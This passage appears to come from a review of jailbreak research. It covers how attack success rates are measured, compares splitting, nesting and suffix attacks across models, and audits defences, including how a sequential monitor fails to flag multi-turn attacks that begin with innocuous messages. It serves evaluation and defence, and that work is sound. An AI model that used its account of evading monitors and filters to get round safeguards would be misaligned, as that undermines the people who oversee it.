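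*JailMeter* (2026) counts a reply as a success only if it reflects the attacker's intent and answers the request completely. One older judging method found 84.9% of the replies that met this standard, but only 53.5% of the replies it counted as successes met it. The older method would therefore report about 59% too many successes on that set of replies (84.9 / 53.5 ≈ 1.59).

Errors like these distort results most when a model is hard to attack. If an attack truly succeeds on a share p of requests, and a judge recognises a share r of the successes but also counts a share f of the failures as successes, the measured rate is

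measured rate = rp + f(1 − p)

In an invented example where r is 90% and f is 10%, a true rate of 50% would come out correctly, but a true rate of 2% would come out as 11.6% and a true rate of 10% as 18%. A model with a true rate of 10% would therefore appear only about one and a half times as vulnerable as a model with a true rate of 2%, when it is actually five times as vulnerable.

### How attempts and turns change the result

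An attack with a 2% chance of success per try has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Researchers could correctly report its success rate as either figure. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore distinguish success per attempt, success within a fixed number of attempts, and the time to the first success.

The 87% figure assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that the attack works 20% of the time on one request in ten and never on the others. The average is still 2% per try, but after 100 tries the attacker will have succeeded on only about 10% of the requests. Researchers therefore can't calculate the success rate after 100 tries from the average for one try. They have to run all 100, or at least report how success varies between requests.

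Each turn in a conversation can count as another attempt. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, used GPT-4o to rate each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted a request as a success if any reply within the turn limit scored at least 4. This rule makes sense because an attacker needs only one useful reply, but it also gives the judge more chances to record a false success. If a judge wrongly rated 1% of harmless replies as successes, independently each time, it would record a false success in 9.6% of ten-turn conversations where every reply was harmless, compared with 1% of harmless replies to a suffix tested with one reply per request.

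### Splitting, nesting and suffixes under one protocol

Hong and colleagues ran the broadest test comparing all three families for their review of prompt security, first published in 2025 and since revised. They ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, using the same 100 harmful requests, the same judges and, where possible, the same settings. They tested only single-turn attacks, so the results don't cover Crescendo and similar methods.

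The table shows the success rates, without a defence, of four attacks that represent the three families. DrAttack, a form of payload splitting, breaks a request into phrases for the model to reassemble. GCG needs white-box access, so the researchers could run it only on the open models.

| Input | Six commercial models | Five open models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| DrAttack (splitting) | 17.2% | 20.0% |
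| DeepInception (nesting) | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| ReNeLLM (nesting) | 32.2% | 27.5% |
| GCG (suffix) | Not tested | 8.2% |

Nesting did best on both commercial and open models. ReNeLLM beat DeepInception on the commercial models, but DeepInception was nearly twice as successful on the open ones. DrAttack and ReNeLLM did worse than plain requests on the open models, which are small and often couldn't follow the rewritten requests.

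GCG's 8.2% is probably a poor measure of what suffixes can do. The suffixes turned 3.8% of replies from harmless to harmful but 31.7% from harmful to harmless, so the models would have given far more harmful replies without them. The settings may explain this. The researchers list a batch size of 1, and if the term means what it does in the original GCG paper, GCG tested one new suffix at each step instead of 512 and would have accepted whatever change it tried.

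Even a shared protocol can give attacks different budgets. DeepInception sent one fixed prompt for each request, while ReNeLLM could rewrite its prompt up to ten times. Hong and colleagues chose the requests from a pool of 300, taking the 50 that 29 models complied with most often without an attack and the 50 they complied with least often. This selection helps to test both attacks and defences, but the absolute success rates don't describe a typical harmful request.

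Success rates can vary more within a family of attacks than between families. DRA and DrAttack both have the model reassemble a disguised request, but on the commercial models DRA succeeded 43.8% of the time and DrAttack 17.2%. Hong and colleagues checked their own broader categories by leaving out one attack at a time. Attacks that transform the prompt, for example by turning it into code, were 2.3 points ahead on commercial models, but 1.7 points behind when the best of them was left out. The researchers conclude that their results don't support a stable ranking of categories.

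Average success rates can also mislead when comparing models. Across 16 attacks, the average success rate was 4.7% against GPT-5.2 and 9.2% against Gemini 3 Flash. However, the most effective attack on each model succeeded 41.8% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 36.0% against Gemini 3 Flash. An attacker who can try several methods will care about the highest rate.

The test also shows why a defence's success rate is of little use without a measure of its side effects. A simple output filter cut attack success on the commercial models from 26.5% to 2.7%, the best result of any defence on those models, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 60.6 points. According to an implementation note, the filter by default blocks any reply that does *not* contain a refusal phrase, so it discards many ordinary answers. The result is therefore very weak evidence about trained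 output classifiers such as Anthropic's.

PrimeGuard, which assesses the risk of a request before deciding how to handle it, did much better on the open models. Attack success fell from 37.9% to 6.9%. Multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4.0 points, but scores on two tests of following detailed instructions fell by 9.9 and 11.7 points, so multiple-choice tests alone would have understated the loss in performance.

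### An audit of defences on readable attacks

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) asked whether defences designed mainly for suffixes also stop attacks in ordinary language. They tested six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, running on a local computer without the filters a commercial service would add. Their 100 single-turn prompts, most of them from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, used role-play, invented characters, hypothetical scenarios and similar framing. Llama Guard 3 classified the replies, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

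Five of the six defences worked on single prompts: SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, a perplexity filter, and two that rewrite the prompt several times and take a majority vote. Pratap and colleagues tested the sixth, a sequential monitor, on conversations that spread a harmful goal over four messages. They call this decomposition, but all four messages are in one conversation, so the test is closer to multi-turn escalation than to an attack using separate requests.

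| Model | Single prompts, no defence | Single prompts, range across five defences | Four-part conversations, monitor active |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0–1% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0–5% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 0–11% | 75.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 11–38% | 56.1% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 28–62.5% | 59.9% |

Four models, including OLMo and DeepSeek, refused every single-turn prompt, but their failure rates in the four-part conversations ranged from 5.0% to 75.7%. DeepSeek did worse in these conversations than Granite, which had failed on more than half of the single-turn prompts.

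The single-turn results were still somewhat informative, since Phi-4 and Granite, the two models that failed on single prompts, also did worse in conversations than three of the other four. The main problem is that the single-turn test was too easy to separate the best models. Even a score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.7%, using the 95% interval that Pratap and colleagues use elsewhere. Most of the prompts were also public, so the developers may have trained their models to refuse them or similar ones. A model can learn to refuse well-known prompts without learning to recognise the same goal in another form.

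The percentages for single prompts and conversations come from different sets of attacks, and Pratap and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. They list no four-part conversations without the monitor, so the audit can't show how much, if at all, the monitor reduced the success rate.

The monitor keeps a running total of the evidence that a conversation is harmful:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

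Here ℓᵢ is positive if message i looks more like part of an attack than part of an ordinary conversation, and negative if the reverse is true. The monitor raises an alarm when the running total G, which cannot fall below zero, reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the four messages of an attack have invented scores of −0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. G is then 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8 after each message, so the attack finishes without an alarm. Ordinary messages lower G towards zero, which protects long innocent conversations from false alarms, but the monitor also gets no warning from a polite opening.

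Attacks succeeded in 2,526 of the 6,000 conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those, or 12%. The original monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. The audit's version of the monitor may explain part of the difference. The original work didn't specify how to add up evidence, so Pratap and colleagues chose the formula themselves. Half of their runs scored messages by keywords, which are unlikely to find much in politely worded questions, and the paper doesn't report these runs separately from those scored by a language model.

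The monitor also raised 523 alarms in conversations where the attack didn't succeed. Pratap and colleagues count these as false alarms, but all 6,000 conversations appear to have been attacks, so some of the alarms may have been correct. If the monitor stopped those conversations, it may have prevented some attacks from succeeding. The test would need to include ordinary conversations to measure false alarms.

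The defences for single prompts made little difference on average. The mean success rate was 13.3% with no defence and between 10.7% and 16.0% with each of the five defences. The perplexity score never flagged a prompt at any of five thresholds, because the prompts were fluent. Erase-and-check gave the same success rate whether it deleted up to 10% or up to 50% of the prompt, because the harmful meaning ran through all of it. One would expect these failures from defences that look for a strange or removable suffix.

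Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe. Their main example is Phi-4, on which attack success rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. They suggest that SmoothLLM's random character changes disrupted the model's refusals but not the meaning of the prompts. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A filter that only blocks prompts cannot make a model more willing to comply, yet attack success rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek with erase-and-check and from 0% to 5% on Gemma with the perplexity filter. Unless the software also changed what the models received, these increases probably came from variation in the replies or in how the judge scored them. The rise on Phi-4 was statistically significant at the 5% level, but with 30 combinations of model and defence, one or two would reach that level by chance.

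### Defences against attackers who adapt

Pratap and colleagues used prompts not designed for any of the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The strongest evidence for this comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences they tested.

Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their developers' original tests, partly because those tests relied on fixed prompts, or on automated searches that used little computation and took no account of the defence. The team behind the adaptive attacks included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the criticism of how defences are tested comes partly from companies that build them.

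A low success rate for one attack family may only show that nobody has adapted it to the defence yet. A defence that stops 99% of existing suffixes and 80% of existing role-play prompts isn't necessarily better against suffixes, because the role-play prompts may have been newer or less familiar to its designers. A fair test would give attackers the same time and resources to adapt each family.

### What is known about current commercial models

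Many of the figures for current models come from their developers. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra included some prompts from an attacker model that was not used in training, and gave adaptive attackers several attempts. These conditions are more demanding than those in most academic studies.

However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, so the results are most useful for comparing its own models, such as Astra, which refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59%. We can't use them to compare Astra with another company's model, and the overall rates don't distinguish between splitting, nesting and suffixes. Anthropic did use outside testers for Constitutional Classifiers++, but chose the questions and paid the rewards itself.

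*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies one standard to models from several companies. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse, such as biology. For each model, it reports how many universal jailbreaks a random search and an expert-guided search each found, and how cheaply someone could find one.

Neither the expert-guided search nor the random search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or the newer Claude and GPT models in the test, though these models may still have some that both searches missed. For the two models where the searches did find universal jailbreaks, the expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many as the random search. Automated testing without expert guidance could therefore greatly underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

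The results for xAI's Grok models show that a new version can improve in one area but not in others. The expert-guided search found universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In every other area, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall. A developer could therefore truthfully claim an improvement by reporting only the biology results.

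### The three families side by side

The table lists forms of splitting and nesting separately because they need different defences. The last column rates the evidence on how well each attack and its main defence work on current models, not only on those from 2023.

| Family | Access | Cost to the attacker | Transfer to other models | Best defence so far | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
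| Dividing: fragments in one prompt | Replies only | Low; often a few tries by hand | Inconsistent, even between versions of one model | Exchange classifier | Moderate for the defence, though few attacks succeeded in the tests; weak for current success rates |
| Dividing: escalation over several turns | Replies only | Several messages, which another model can write | The method transfers, but the attacker adapts the messages to each model | Training on multi-turn attacks, with a check that reads the whole conversation | Good that context helps the attacker; moderate for the defences |
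| Dividing: separate harmless requests | Replies only, and someone or something to combine the answers | Planning the parts and checking the answers | Works with any model that answers the parts | Monitoring across requests, if the provider can link them | Moderate; modest gains in tests and one well-documented campaign |
| Nesting: stories and unfinished tasks | Replies only | From one message to dozens of tries | Varies greatly between models | Refusal training on varied formats, with a good output classifier | Good that results vary by model; weak for extra layers |
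| Nesting: instructions in documents or model outputs | A way to place text where a model will read it | Low for a fixed instruction, higher for an adapted one | Varies greatly; some recent models resist well | Keeping untrusted text away from any model that can act | Strong in principle, but only for tasks that allow the separation |
| Adversarial suffix | Weights and gradients for the search; replies only to try the result elsewhere | High for the search, low for each reuse | Often good within a model family, poor between families | Secret weights, with an output or exchange classifier | Strong for small open models; moderate for poor transfer to current closed models |
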